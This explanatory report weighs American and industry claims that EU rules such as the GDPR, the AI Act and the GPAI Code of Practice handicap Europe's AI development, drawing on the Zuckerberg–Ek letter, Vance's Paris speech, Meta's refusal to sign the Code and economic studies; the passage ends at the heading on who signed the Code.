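# The claim by US officials and tech leaders that EU AI rules handicap Europe

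## The European rules and the Zuckerberg–Ek letter of August 2024

Senior American officials and technology executives argue that the European Union's rules on data and artificial intelligence (AI) hold back Europe's development and use of AI. Those who have made the argument since 2024 include US Vice President JD Vance, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek, the Swedish founder of the music-streaming company Spotify.

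The handicap claim is that the rules harm Europe. American officials often add a discrimination claim, that the rules fall unfairly on American companies. Either claim can be true without the other. A rule might slow down a start-up in Lyon while treating companies of all nationalities alike, or cost Google a great deal without harming European firms.

### The four laws

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, governs personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. A company needs a legal ground to use such data, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" of its own. A legitimate interest counts only if the rights and interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it. National authorities enforce the law, and the authority in the country where a company has its EU headquarters leads on cross-border cases. Meta has its EU headquarters in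 Dublin, so its lead regulator is the Irish Data Protection Commission.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers illegal content and other risks on online platforms and search engines. Its heaviest duties fall on services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) addresses market power by limiting how the largest platforms, or "gatekeepers", may treat rivals and users. Apple, for example, must let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers outside its App Store. American complaints about European tech rules usually include both laws, though neither is mainly about AI.

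The AI Act, the newest of the four, came into force at the beginning of August 2024 (European Newsroom, 2024). It sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices outright, including social scoring and, with narrow exceptions, software that infers employees' emotions. High-risk systems are those used in sensitive fields such as hiring, education or policing. Their providers must manage risks, check the quality of the training data, document the system and make human oversight possible. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to lighter disclosure rules, so that people know when they are dealing with a machine or its output. Most other uses, such as spam filters, face almost no requirements.

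A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models such as GPT, Claude or Llama, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies use to build products. Their providers must write technical documentation, inform the developers who build on the model, keep a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. A voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 gives them one way to show that they comply. Stricter duties apply to systemic-risk models, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must also test them, reduce the serious risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) points out that these provisions also apply to developers outside the EU who place a model on the European market.

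Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are exempt from some requirements, as The Next Web's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (September 2026) explains. A provider that publishes the weights, the architecture and usage information under a genuinely free licence need not write the documentation for regulators and downstream developers, but it still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. A licence that forbids commercial use or caps the number of users does not qualify, and systemic-risk models get no exemption under any licence.

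Meta's Llama models fit this exemption poorly. The *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate licence. The largest Llama model at the time of the letter, Llama 3.1 405B, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train by Meta's figures, nearly four times the threshold.

Fines for banned practices can reach 7% of worldwide annual turnover or €35 million, and fines for GPAI providers 3% or €15 million, whichever is more in each case. In August 2024 the Act was law, but companies did not yet have to do anything under it. The bans applied from February 2025 and the GPAI duties from August 2025. Under the original timetable, most high-risk duties were to apply from August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. A 2026 amendment, the digital omnibus on AI, delayed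 some of these dates.

### The letter

Zuckerberg and Ek published their letter in *The Economist* on 21 August 2024, under the title *Mark Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek on Why Europe Should Embrace Open-Source AI*. They begin by arguing that open-weight models, which they call "open-source", let developers use the latest advances at low cost, give institutions more control over their data and keep power from concentrating in a few large companies. They write that Europe is especially well placed to benefit because it has more open-source developers than America.

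Zuckerberg and Ek blame fragmented regulation, saying that companies face overlapping laws and inconsistent guidance on how to comply with them. Their main example is the GDPR, which they call a directive although it is a regulation. The error matters a little because an EU directive leaves each country to write its own version, whereas a regulation applies the same text in every country. The differences they complain of come mostly from how different authorities apply the GDPR.

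Zuckerberg and Ek say that regulating against known harms is necessary, but that "pre-emptive regulation of theoretical harms" will stifle young technologies such as open-source AI. Their most serious charge is that laws designed to increase European sovereignty and competitiveness are achieving the opposite. In support, they cite complaints about regulation from chief executives in other industries and the growing gap between the number of tech leaders from Europe and the numbers from America and Asia, though neither fact separates the effect of regulation from other possible causes.

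Zuckerberg and Ek never name the AI Act. Their remark about theoretical harms seems to refer to it, since the Act had come into force three weeks earlier and places requirements on models before anyone has shown that they cause harm. The first of their two concrete examples, however, is a GDPR dispute over training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The second is an upcoming version of Llama that understands images, which Meta would withhold from Europe because of "regulatory uncertainty". They do not say which rule was uncertain, though the preceding paragraph is about the GDPR.

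The letter can be read as a complaint about uneven enforcement rather than about regulation itself. Much of the text supports that reading, including the closing request for clearer policies and more consistent enforcement. The passage on theoretical harms does not fit it, because there Zuckerberg and Ek object to what a law covers, however evenly the authorities apply it.

Some readers found the alliance of the two men odd. In *Spotify & Meta Love Open Source AI and the DMA, Wait* (2024), the technology writer M.G. Siegler noted that Ek had championed the DMA in Spotify's long fight with Apple, while the same law treats Meta as a gatekeeper. In this view, the letter singles out the GDPR but omits the DMA, which many executives, including Meta's, would also criticize. Siegler agreed with much of the complaint about European regulation, which gives his objection more weight than it would have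 from a defender of Brussels.

Meta also had a commercial stake. Giving away Llama's weights had put its competitors under financial pressure, as TIME reported of Zuckerberg's earlier manifesto on the subject, so a Europe friendlier to open weights would suit Meta's strategy. The technology site The Decoder noted that the AI Act already had exemptions for open-source AI and suggested that Zuckerberg and Ek might want to avoid disclosing their training data. *The Openness Imperative* (2024), published that October by the AI Now Institute, warned more generally that talk of openness can help large technology companies consolidate their position. None of this refutes the letter, but both of its examples of harm concern Meta's products, while it credits Spotify's success to early investment in AI, which Spotify made as a European company.

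A wider group took up the argument a month later. Ericsson's *Open letter* (2024), published by the Swedish telecoms company on 19 September, reproduces the group's letter and states that Meta coordinated it. ANSA's *Businesses, researchers urge EU to change AI strategy* (2024) counted fifty companies and researchers among the signatories, including Prada, Pirelli and the eyewear maker EssilorLuxottica. RTÉ's *Tech companies warn over EU AI regulation* also named the German software company SAP. The complaint thus had support from European companies both in the technology sector and well outside it. The request was narrower than in August. The signatories wanted "harmonised, consistent, quick and clear decisions" under EU data rules so that companies could train AI on European data. Like the August letter, theirs did not mention the AI Act.

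*Spotify, Meta and others blast EU's decision-making on AI and data privacy* (2024), an AFP report published by Fortune, gave the European Commission's position that all companies in the EU had to abide by the privacy rules. Business opinion was also mixed. Six days after the open letter, the Commission's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024) announced a first group of firms, large and small, that had volunteered to start applying the AI Act's principles early. A company could consistently sign both, since the letter was about data protection and the pledges were about the AI Act.

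### The dispute over Facebook and Instagram posts

In the spring of 2024 Meta told its European users that from 26 June it would train AI on what adults had shared publicly on Facebook and Instagram. It relied on legitimate interest rather than consent, so anyone who objected had to fill in a form. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints in eleven countries. In mid-June the Irish Data Protection Commission, speaking for its European counterparts as well, asked Meta to delay, and Meta paused the plan.

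Meta presented the pause as a loss for Europeans. The Next Web's report on the letter, *Meta, Spotify CEOs slap down European officials for 'stifling' AI innovation* (2024), quoted noyb's answer that Meta could roll out its AI in Europe if it would just ask people to agree. The central dispute is whether Meta can treat silence as permission. Most people stay silent, so an opt-out gives Meta nearly everyone's data, while an opt-in excludes most of it.

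The GDPR does not explicitly settle how it applies to large language models, because it predates them. Data protection authorities had to decide whether a commercial interest in building a model could justify using millions of people's posts without asking them, and whether someone who posted a photograph in 2012 could reasonably have expected this use. They also disagreed on whether a trained model still contains personal data, in which case people might demand its correction or deletion. Hamburg's authority argued in July 2024 that a language model does not store such data, but the European authorities collectively later declined to adopt that as a general rule.

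In September 2024 the Irish commission asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together all the national authorities, for a common answer. The Board replied on 17 December that a developer can rely on legitimate interest if it passes a three-step test: the interest must be lawful and clearly defined, the use of the data must be necessary to pursue it, and people's rights must not outweigh it, taking into account what they could reasonably expect. Whether a model counts as anonymous depends on how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from it. The Board left individual cases to the national authorities.

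Meta announced in April 2025 that it would go ahead with the training, and started on 27 May. By then it had responded to the Irish commission's recommendations with a longer notice period, a simpler objection form and steps to remove identifying details from the data. A consumer organisation from the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia sought an injunction to stop the training, but the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused it on 23 May. The judges took the preliminary view that Meta had a legitimate interest, could not have achieved its aim as effectively by milder means, and had given users adequate ways to keep their posts out. They also saw no breach of the DMA. The ruling came in urgent proceedings and does not bind courts in other countries.

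The episode supports part of the letter. No authority had found that Meta broke the law, the regulators did lack a common position, and resolving the matter delayed Meta by eleven months, a long time in a fast-moving field. But Meta got what it wanted without any change to the GDPR, and users got better notice and an easier way to refuse. This is decent evidence that European enforcement was slow, but much weaker evidence that the law itself prevents anyone from training AI on European data.

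### What reached Europe

The prediction about Llama came true through Meta's own terms of use. On 25 September 2024 Meta released Llama 3.2, which included the first Llama models that could interpret images. The licence grants worldwide rights but requires users to follow an acceptable use policy, which withheld the multimodal models, those that handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the EU. The text-only versions remained available. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* repeated the clause in April 2025. Both released Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, are multimodal, so the clause covered the whole release. The OSAI Index, a European register of how open AI models are, lists Meta's online interface for Llama 4 as unavailable in the EU too. In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, one contributor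 cited the exclusion of Europeans as a reason to stop calling Llama 4 open source.

According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a company based outside the EU may build a product on the multimodal models and sell it to Europeans, even using developers in its EU office, but a company based in Berlin may not. The clause therefore put European firms at a disadvantage against foreign competitors in their home market. This is the sort of harm that Zuckerberg and Ek had warned of, but its immediate cause was a term in Meta's licence. Legal uncertainty may well have been the motive, but Meta's help page still carried the restriction in August 2026, more than a year after the training dispute had ended in Meta's favour. Perhaps Meta had other legal worries, or perhaps nobody went back to revise the terms of old models.

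Europeans still had access to the technology in the meantime. Two weeks before Llama 3.2 came out, the French developer Mistral released Pixtral 12B, an open-weight model that reads images, without any restriction on Europeans. Pixtral was much smaller than Meta's largest vision model, so Europeans did lose something, but they lost only one supplier. Siegler had already wondered why Ek had not called Mistral if he wanted a partner in open-source AI.

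Meta's consumer products arrived late in Europe. Its assistant Meta AI, available in the United States since September 2023, reached 41 European countries in March 2025, at first only for text conversations. Such delays predated the letter. Fortune noted that Meta had brought its social network Threads to the EU several months late in 2023, and that Google had also held back AI tools. The handicap claim is well supported here, at least if a wait of a year or more for a chatbot counts as a handicap.

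By 2026 the wait had shrunk, at least officially. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Llama's successor launched on 8 April. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a type of document the AI Act requires, gives the same date for the model's placement on the EU market, though this is a legal date and individual features may have followed later. The training data included public Facebook and Instagram posts and material in the EU's official languages. Zuckerberg and Ek's warning that the most powerful models would not reflect Europe's languages and culture no longer looks right for Meta's own flagship, though the summary gives no figure for the European share of the data.

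Meanwhile, Meta had become less consistent everywhere about the openness that the letter promised. Muse Spark was proprietary at launch, unlike Llama. Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as multimodal and gives its licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with the same terms for Europeans as for everyone else. Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he used it to urge Washington to remove hurdles, including disadvantages in training data, that make it harder for American open-source models to compete with Chinese ones. His complaint about US policy was rather similar to the one that he and Ek had made about European rules two years earlier.

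A much larger release followed on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents a multimodal model with 816 billion parameters. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) criticises the restrictions in its licence: a compulsory "Built with Muse" label, a separate agreement for companies with high revenue, an acceptable use policy, and the extension of all these terms to the model's outputs. Lambert does not list an exclusion of Europeans. Days earlier, however, Meta had introduced a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it wants to keep proprietary, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Developers in both Europe and the US are therefore unable to download Meta's best model.

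## JD Vance's Paris speech of February 2025 and the evidence on Europe's lag

Six months after the Zuckerberg–Ek letter, the US government took up the argument. On 11 February 2025 JD Vance, three weeks into his term as vice president, addressed the AI Action Summit in Paris, which French president Emmanuel Macron and Indian prime minister Narendra Modi co-hosted. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described a widening three-way rift over AI. Broadly, the US wanted light regulation, Europe wanted rules, and China was expanding through state-linked companies.

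Signatories to the summit's declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, called for AI that is ethical, safe and respectful of human rights, and favoured open models. Climate Action counted 63 signatories, including the EU and the African Union Commission, while ThePrint counted 58 countries plus the same two bodies. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security, a different complaint from Vance's. The declaration places no legal duties on companies, so neither refusal was a judgment on EU law.

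### What Vance said about European law

Press reports differ on which laws Vance attacked. According to the full transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he named the DSA and the GDPR. He did not mention the AI Act, although its first bans had started to apply nine days earlier.

Vance objected to the DSA on speech grounds, saying that it made American companies take down content and police "so-called misinformation", which he distinguished from protecting children online. He said that the GDPR left smaller firms to pay "endless legal compliance costs" or risk massive fines, and that some blocked European users instead. The Los Angeles Times did block European readers when the GDPR took effect in May 2018.

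Vance introduced both examples as burdens on "US innovators of all sizes", so the small firms he had in mind were American. He came closest to discussing the AI Act when he asked for international rules that foster AI rather than strangle it, and urged Europeans in particular to be more optimistic. Listeners could reasonably take that as a reference to the Act, but he didn't criticise any of its provisions.

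Vance compared the promise of AI to that of the steam engine. He argued that an industrial revolution needs people who take risks, and that excessive regulation deters them and "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He said America leads because it has kept its regulatory environment open. He cited an estimate that the world would spend about $700 billion on AI in 2028, with over half of it going to the United States, and invited other countries to follow the American model if it made sense for them.

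The argument is weak where it moves from America's lead to the cause of that lead, because a spending forecast shows where money will go but not why. Vance himself offered a second explanation when he complained that too many friendly countries were deindustrialising and driving reliable power off their grids. If he is right about energy, Europe would still lag even if it repealed all its digital laws.

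Vance then made a demand on behalf of American companies. He said that reports of foreign governments "tightening the screws" on US technology firms troubled the administration, that America "cannot and will not accept that", and that tightening them was a "terrible mistake" for those countries as well as for the United States. Only the last of these statements is the handicap claim. The refusal to accept the rules implies that they harm Americans, not only Europeans. Vance did not say that European rules treat American firms worse than European ones, so the discrimination claim is at most implicit.

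He also promised that the most powerful AI systems would be built in the United States, with American chips, and that America would be other countries' "partner of choice". Europe might use AI more freely if it took his advice, but he did not offer to help it catch up as a developer.

Macron and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, partly accepted the criticism. The day before Vance's speech, Macron said that Europe had to "resynchronise" with the rest of the world. He promised simpler rules and €109 billion of investment in French AI, though he still wanted international rules to make AI trustworthy. Von der Leyen denied that Europe had already lost the race. She defended the AI Act for replacing 27 sets of national rules with one, an argument the Trump administration has since used against separate AI laws in the American states. She also announced a plan to mobilise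 €200 billion for AI. The promise to "cut red tape" in the headline of Adamson and Madhani's *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'* (2025) came from her, not Vance.

### Who asks for regulation

Vance told the summit that the people who demand the most aggressive regulation very often have an established position in the market. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whom the rules would benefit. This reasoning has some merit because much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it is a greater burden for a firm with ten employees than for one with ten thousand.

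Research on the GDPR gives this some support. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics services, more than 27,000 websites used. Just after the GDPR took effect, the sites cut their use of these suppliers by 15%. They were more likely to drop small ones, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Both effects had faded overall by the end of 2018 but lasted in advertising.

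However, the premise does not describe European politics well. Meta, a massive incumbent, had spent the previous months complaining about EU rules, and the Digital Markets Act applies only to incumbents.

The premise fit better in 2026, when American AI companies did ask for regulation. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) relayed a Politico report that executives wanted a formal framework after the government had put export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of OpenAI's latest model. They considered this improvised regime worse than anything President Biden had proposed. Their complaint about unpredictability resembles the one in the Zuckerberg–Ek letter, but here the cause was a lack of settled law. The administration was also having second thoughts. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* contrasts the Paris speech with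 the administration's reaction to a powerful new model.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind endorsed the call. On 14 September Vance told reporters that AI companies "begging the government to regulate them" felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) notes that he did not name the companies or say what they stood to gain.

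He was more specific on the All-In podcast, which Times of Oman's *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026) quotes at length. He said companies that think they are building Frankenstein should stop and give others the tools to defend themselves. Amodei is the most obvious target of the Trojan horse warning, but Vance added that everyone he knew considered Amodei earnest and not after regulatory capture, meaning rules that a company shapes to suit itself. By early October, according to Vedomosti's *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026), Vance was comparing the furore over AI, and the attempts to regulate it, to governments' response to Covid-19.

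Even so, by then he disagreed with Brussels more about which rules to have than about whether to have any. In the exchange that IANS reported, he said the administration wanted to "regulate smartly" and that Congress and the White House should ideally agree on the rules so that they would last.

### The size of the gap

By the usual measures, Europe is far behind in developing AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses the research institute Epoch AI's list of notable models, credits the United States with 50 models for 2025, China with 30 and Europe with 2. One of the European models is British and the other French, so the EU's total is one.

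Epoch selects models by hand, for reasons such as technical advances or citations, so its list is not a complete count. It also keeps adding older models, so totals from different editions are not directly comparable. The previous year's edition counted 40 American models and 3 European ones for 2024. According to the new edition, releases fell in every major region in 2025, even though its American count for that year is 50. Still, the method cannot explain a gap as large as 50 to 2.

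Europe also trails the United States in investment and infrastructure. Stanford HAI found that American investment in generative AI in 2025 far exceeded that of China and Europe combined. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country.

The gap in AI use is harder to establish. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that about 20% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. American surveys use different questions and often include smaller firms, so a direct comparison would be misleading. The claim that EU rules handicap Europe covers both developing and using AI, but nearly all the striking figures are about development.

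### Draghi's diagnosis

*The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), the most influential European account of the lag, came out five months before Vance's speech. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, wrote it at the Commission's request. He agreed with much of the American criticism. He counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and he criticised the EU's habit of dictating business practices in advance to avert possible risks. One of his examples was the AI Act's extra duties for models above a fixed threshold of computing power.

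Draghi went further a year later, in a September 2025 speech, when he called for a pause in introducing the AI Act's high-risk duties until the EU better understood their drawbacks. The handicap claim therefore also comes from a European with no American company to protect.

But regulation is only one of the problems Draghi lists. The EU raises about 5% of the world's venture capital, against 52% for the United States. Young companies can find a first investor in Europe but often look abroad for the large sums they need to grow, and nearly 30% of the European start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters out of the EU. The single market is also divided, so a company that expands from Belgium to Poland meets different tax, insolvency and employment law. European companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, and they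 face a shortage of advanced digital skills. Draghi put the extra investment that Europe needs at €750–800 billion a year.

Some of these causes, such as differing national insolvency laws and limits on how pension funds may invest, are also regulation in a broad sense. Days after the Paris summit, Draghi cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that barriers inside Europe are equivalent to a tariff of about 45% on manufactured goods and 110% on services. Economists dispute such figures because the estimates count every unexplained shortfall in trade as a barrier. If the figures are even roughly right, though, the obstacles that cost Europe most are national rules that neither Vance nor Zuckerberg and Ek mentioned, and the remedy would often be more EU law.

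Draghi did not calculate how much of the lag each cause explains. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, yet the country has kept its lead. This suggests that a drain of talent does not fully explain Europe's lag.

### What the GDPR cost

Most economists who have studied the GDPR find real costs. In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in the EU and the United States before and after the law took effect. Relative to American start-ups, those in the EU closed about 18% fewer deals a week and raised about 40% less per deal on average. The comparison removes trends common to both places, but not the effects of other events that hit only Europe in those months. The study also covers only the first months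 after the change, when investors knew least about how regulators would behave.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and launches of new ones fell by half. Many of the lost apps had few users, but the economists argue that the loss still matters because nobody can tell in advance which new app will succeed. The GDPR applies to any app with European users, wherever its developer lives, so the study is better evidence of reduced choice than of a disadvantage for European developers against foreign ones.

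The study closest to AI is *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024) by Mert Demirer, Diego Jiménez Hernández, Dean Li and Sida Peng. They used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare its European customers with similar American ones. After the GDPR, the European firms stored 26% less data and processed 15% less, as if the law had made data about 20% more expensive. Part of that drop is intended, since the GDPR bars companies from keeping personal data they do not need. But AI companies depend on data, so an increase of that size handicaps them even if the privacy gained justifies it. None of these studies puts a value on that privacy.

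Vance's remark about small firms thus has decent support, but a 20% increase in the cost of one input cannot explain the 50-to-2 gap in AI models.

### The AI Act and the problem of timing

There are forecasts of the AI Act's effects but hardly any measurements. The best known is Benjamin Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), published by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law. It estimated that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. CEPS, whose researchers had worked on the cost study that Mueller used, objected that he had misread it. The study's estimate of a 17% overhead applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that were not already doing any of the required work, such as testing and documentation. Both studies estimated the costs of the Commission's first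 draft, which had no separate chapter on GPAI models.

When Vance spoke, little of the Act beyond its bans applied, so nobody could have measured its effect. Most of the high-risk duties had still not begun in May 2026, when, as Axios' *AI+ Government* reported, the European Parliament agreed to weaken and delay the rules. Europe's lag began before the Act was enforced, so enforcement cannot have caused it.

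Defenders of the handicap claim can reasonably reply that investors look ahead. Someone who funded a medical AI start-up in 2022 expected it to be selling products in 2026, and the Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021. Uncertainty about the final text may even have been worse than the text itself. In December 2022 the German initiative appliedAI and several partner associations published a survey of 113 European AI start-ups and 15 venture capital firms. Half of the start-ups expected the Act to slow AI innovation in Europe, 16% were considering giving up AI or leaving the EU, and 11 of the 15 investors expected European start-ups to become less competitive. Respondents who disliked the proposed law had reason to predict the worst, and those considering leaving may not have left, but the argument is about the expectations of start-ups and investors like these.

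Fear of the AI Act may have widened the gap after the Commission proposed it in 2021, but did not create the gap, however. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI presented GPT-3 in 2020. On dates alone, the GDPR is a more plausible cause, since it took effect in 2018 and the EU had a data protection directive as early as 1995. But by 2018 the American companies that would pay for the AI boom were already giants.

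Countries outside the EU provide a rough check on the claim. The AI Act does not bind British or Canadian developers in their home markets, yet Epoch's list of notable models for 2025 has one from each country, the same number as from France. South Korea, which has more people than Canada but fewer than Britain or France, has five.

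## The Code of Practice and Meta's refusal to sign, April 2025 to late 2026

In Paris, Vance did not criticise any provision of the AI Act. Two months later, the US government objected to the draft Code of Practice for GPAI models, which was written under the Act. Meta then refused to sign the finished Code.

### What the Code asks for

The AI Act states the duties of GPAI providers in broad terms. For instance, it requires a policy for complying with copyright law but barely specifies what the policy should contain. The Code supplies the detail. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the Code, which was published on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began to apply. The thirteen experts received more than 1,600 written submissions.

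Two of the Code's three chapters apply to all GPAI providers. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for providers to document their models for regulators and for companies that build on them. Under the copyright chapter, programs that collect training material from the web must obey robots.txt, the file in which website owners list pages that such programs should leave alone. The programs must also avoid sites that courts or public authorities have found to infringe copyright persistently and on a commercial scale, according to Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*.

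The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models. They must write a framework setting out how they will keep the risks from their models acceptable, and they must report serious incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, the first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem.

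Companies that sign the Code face a lighter procedure. The European Commission says it will focus on checking whether they follow the Code. It also promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

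A provider that does not sign has the same duties under the AI Act. It must tell the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises GPAI models, what it has done to comply and why that is enough. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis" that compares the provider's own measures with those in the Code. It also warns that providers that do not sign may get more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will know less about them.

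### Pressure on the drafters

In late April 2025 Bloomberg reported that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission and several European governments arguing against adopting the Code in its current form. The governments had a say because their representatives sit on the AI Board, which helps assess whether a code is adequate. Press coverage gave few details of the letter's reasoning. Companies were already complaining that the draft went beyond the AI Act. In February Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, had called its requirements "unworkable and technically unfeasible".

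The Commission confirmed receiving the letter, and drafting continued. The Code missed its legal deadline of 2 May by ten weeks. The Commission said participants had asked for more time, and the dates alone cannot show whether American pressure contributed to the delay.

Others thought the drafters were conceding too much to the companies. In March, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. They called it dangerous and undemocratic that the third draft let providers choose whether to assess some risks to fundamental rights and democracy. At the end of April, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and its German counterpart LobbyControl published *Coded for Privileged Access*, which argued that model developers had weakened the Code with the help of special workshops with the drafters, while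 civil society groups had far less opportunity to take part.

The two complaints are compatible, since the Code can exceed the law in one place and fall short of it in another. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the Parliament's negotiators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright in the final version. He added that "model providers obtained important concessions" and so had no excuse for not upholding the Code.

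### Kaplan's statement and the "Stop the Clock" letter

Kaplan announced on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025 that Meta would not sign the Code, writing that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Bloomberg's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) quotes his objections that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He predicted that this overreach would "throttle" the development and deployment of frontier (most capable) models in Europe and stunt European companies that wanted to build businesses on them. Kaplan was making the handicap claim, but he did not say that the Code discriminated against American companies.

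In the version of the post that TipRanks reproduces, he also says that 44 of Europe's largest businesses, including Bosch, Siemens, SAP, Airbus and BNP, had signed a letter asking the Commission to "Stop the Clock". AFP's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) reported on 3 July that 46 executives were behind the letter, including the heads of Airbus and Mistral.

The business leaders asked for a two-year pause before key obligations took effect. In passages quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, they asked for it to cover both the high-risk duties and the GPAI duties, to give companies time to prepare and the EU time to simplify the rules. Some governments were sympathetic. Poland had raised a possible pause at a ministerial meeting in June, and the Czech Republic wanted at least two years, as IAPP reported. The Commission refused, and the GPAI duties began on schedule in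 August 2025, although the EU later delayed the high-risk duties.

The letter shows that large European companies shared Meta's unease about the AI Act. It is poor evidence against the Code, because the Code was not finished when they wrote it. One of their complaints was that the "much anticipated code of practice" had yet to appear. Mistral backed the letter and then signed the Code.

### Does the Code go beyond the AI Act?

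Kaplan gave no examples of measures that went beyond the law. The European Commission says there are none, because the Code only helps providers meet duties they already have. Comparing individual measures with the legal articles they are based on supports the Commission on some points and Kaplan on others.

The robots.txt measure follows the Act closely. Article 53 requires a provider's copyright policy to identify and respect copyright owners' opt-outs from text and data mining, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". The measure, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, repeats that phrase and names a widely used technical standard. The incident deadlines also add detail to an existing duty. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets deadlines in days. The AI Act itself sets limits of between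 2 and 15 days for serious incidents involving high-risk systems, so the drafters had an existing scale to draw on.

Kaplan has a better case on outside testing. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models, as CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains. It does not require outside evaluators, and the Act's preamble treats internal and independent external testing as options. The Code asks signatories to use "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" as well as their own staff, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* notes with approval. It allows exceptions, for example when a provider has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The Code's copyright chapter also asks signatories to give rights holders a way to lodge complaints, which Article 53 does not mention.

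These additions are real, but "far beyond" exaggerates them. In principle, a provider that dislikes them can comply in some other way, though how free that choice is remains disputed. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports that Barry Scannell and Leo Moore, lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry, question whether a code that protects its signatories in this way is truly voluntary. The gap analysis adds to the doubt, because Meta would explain itself in it by reference to the measures it had rejected. Kaplan could have used this to make the stronger argument that the Code acquires some of the force of law even though the Parliament never voted on its details.

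His point about legal uncertainty is weaker. Signatories do face some uncertainty, since the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. But companies that don't sign face more, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) points out. Meta may have worried that courts or opponents would hold it to voluntary promises, especially on copyright, because authors in California were suing it for training Llama on pirated books. Anthropic, however, signed while facing a similar lawsuit.

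### Who signed

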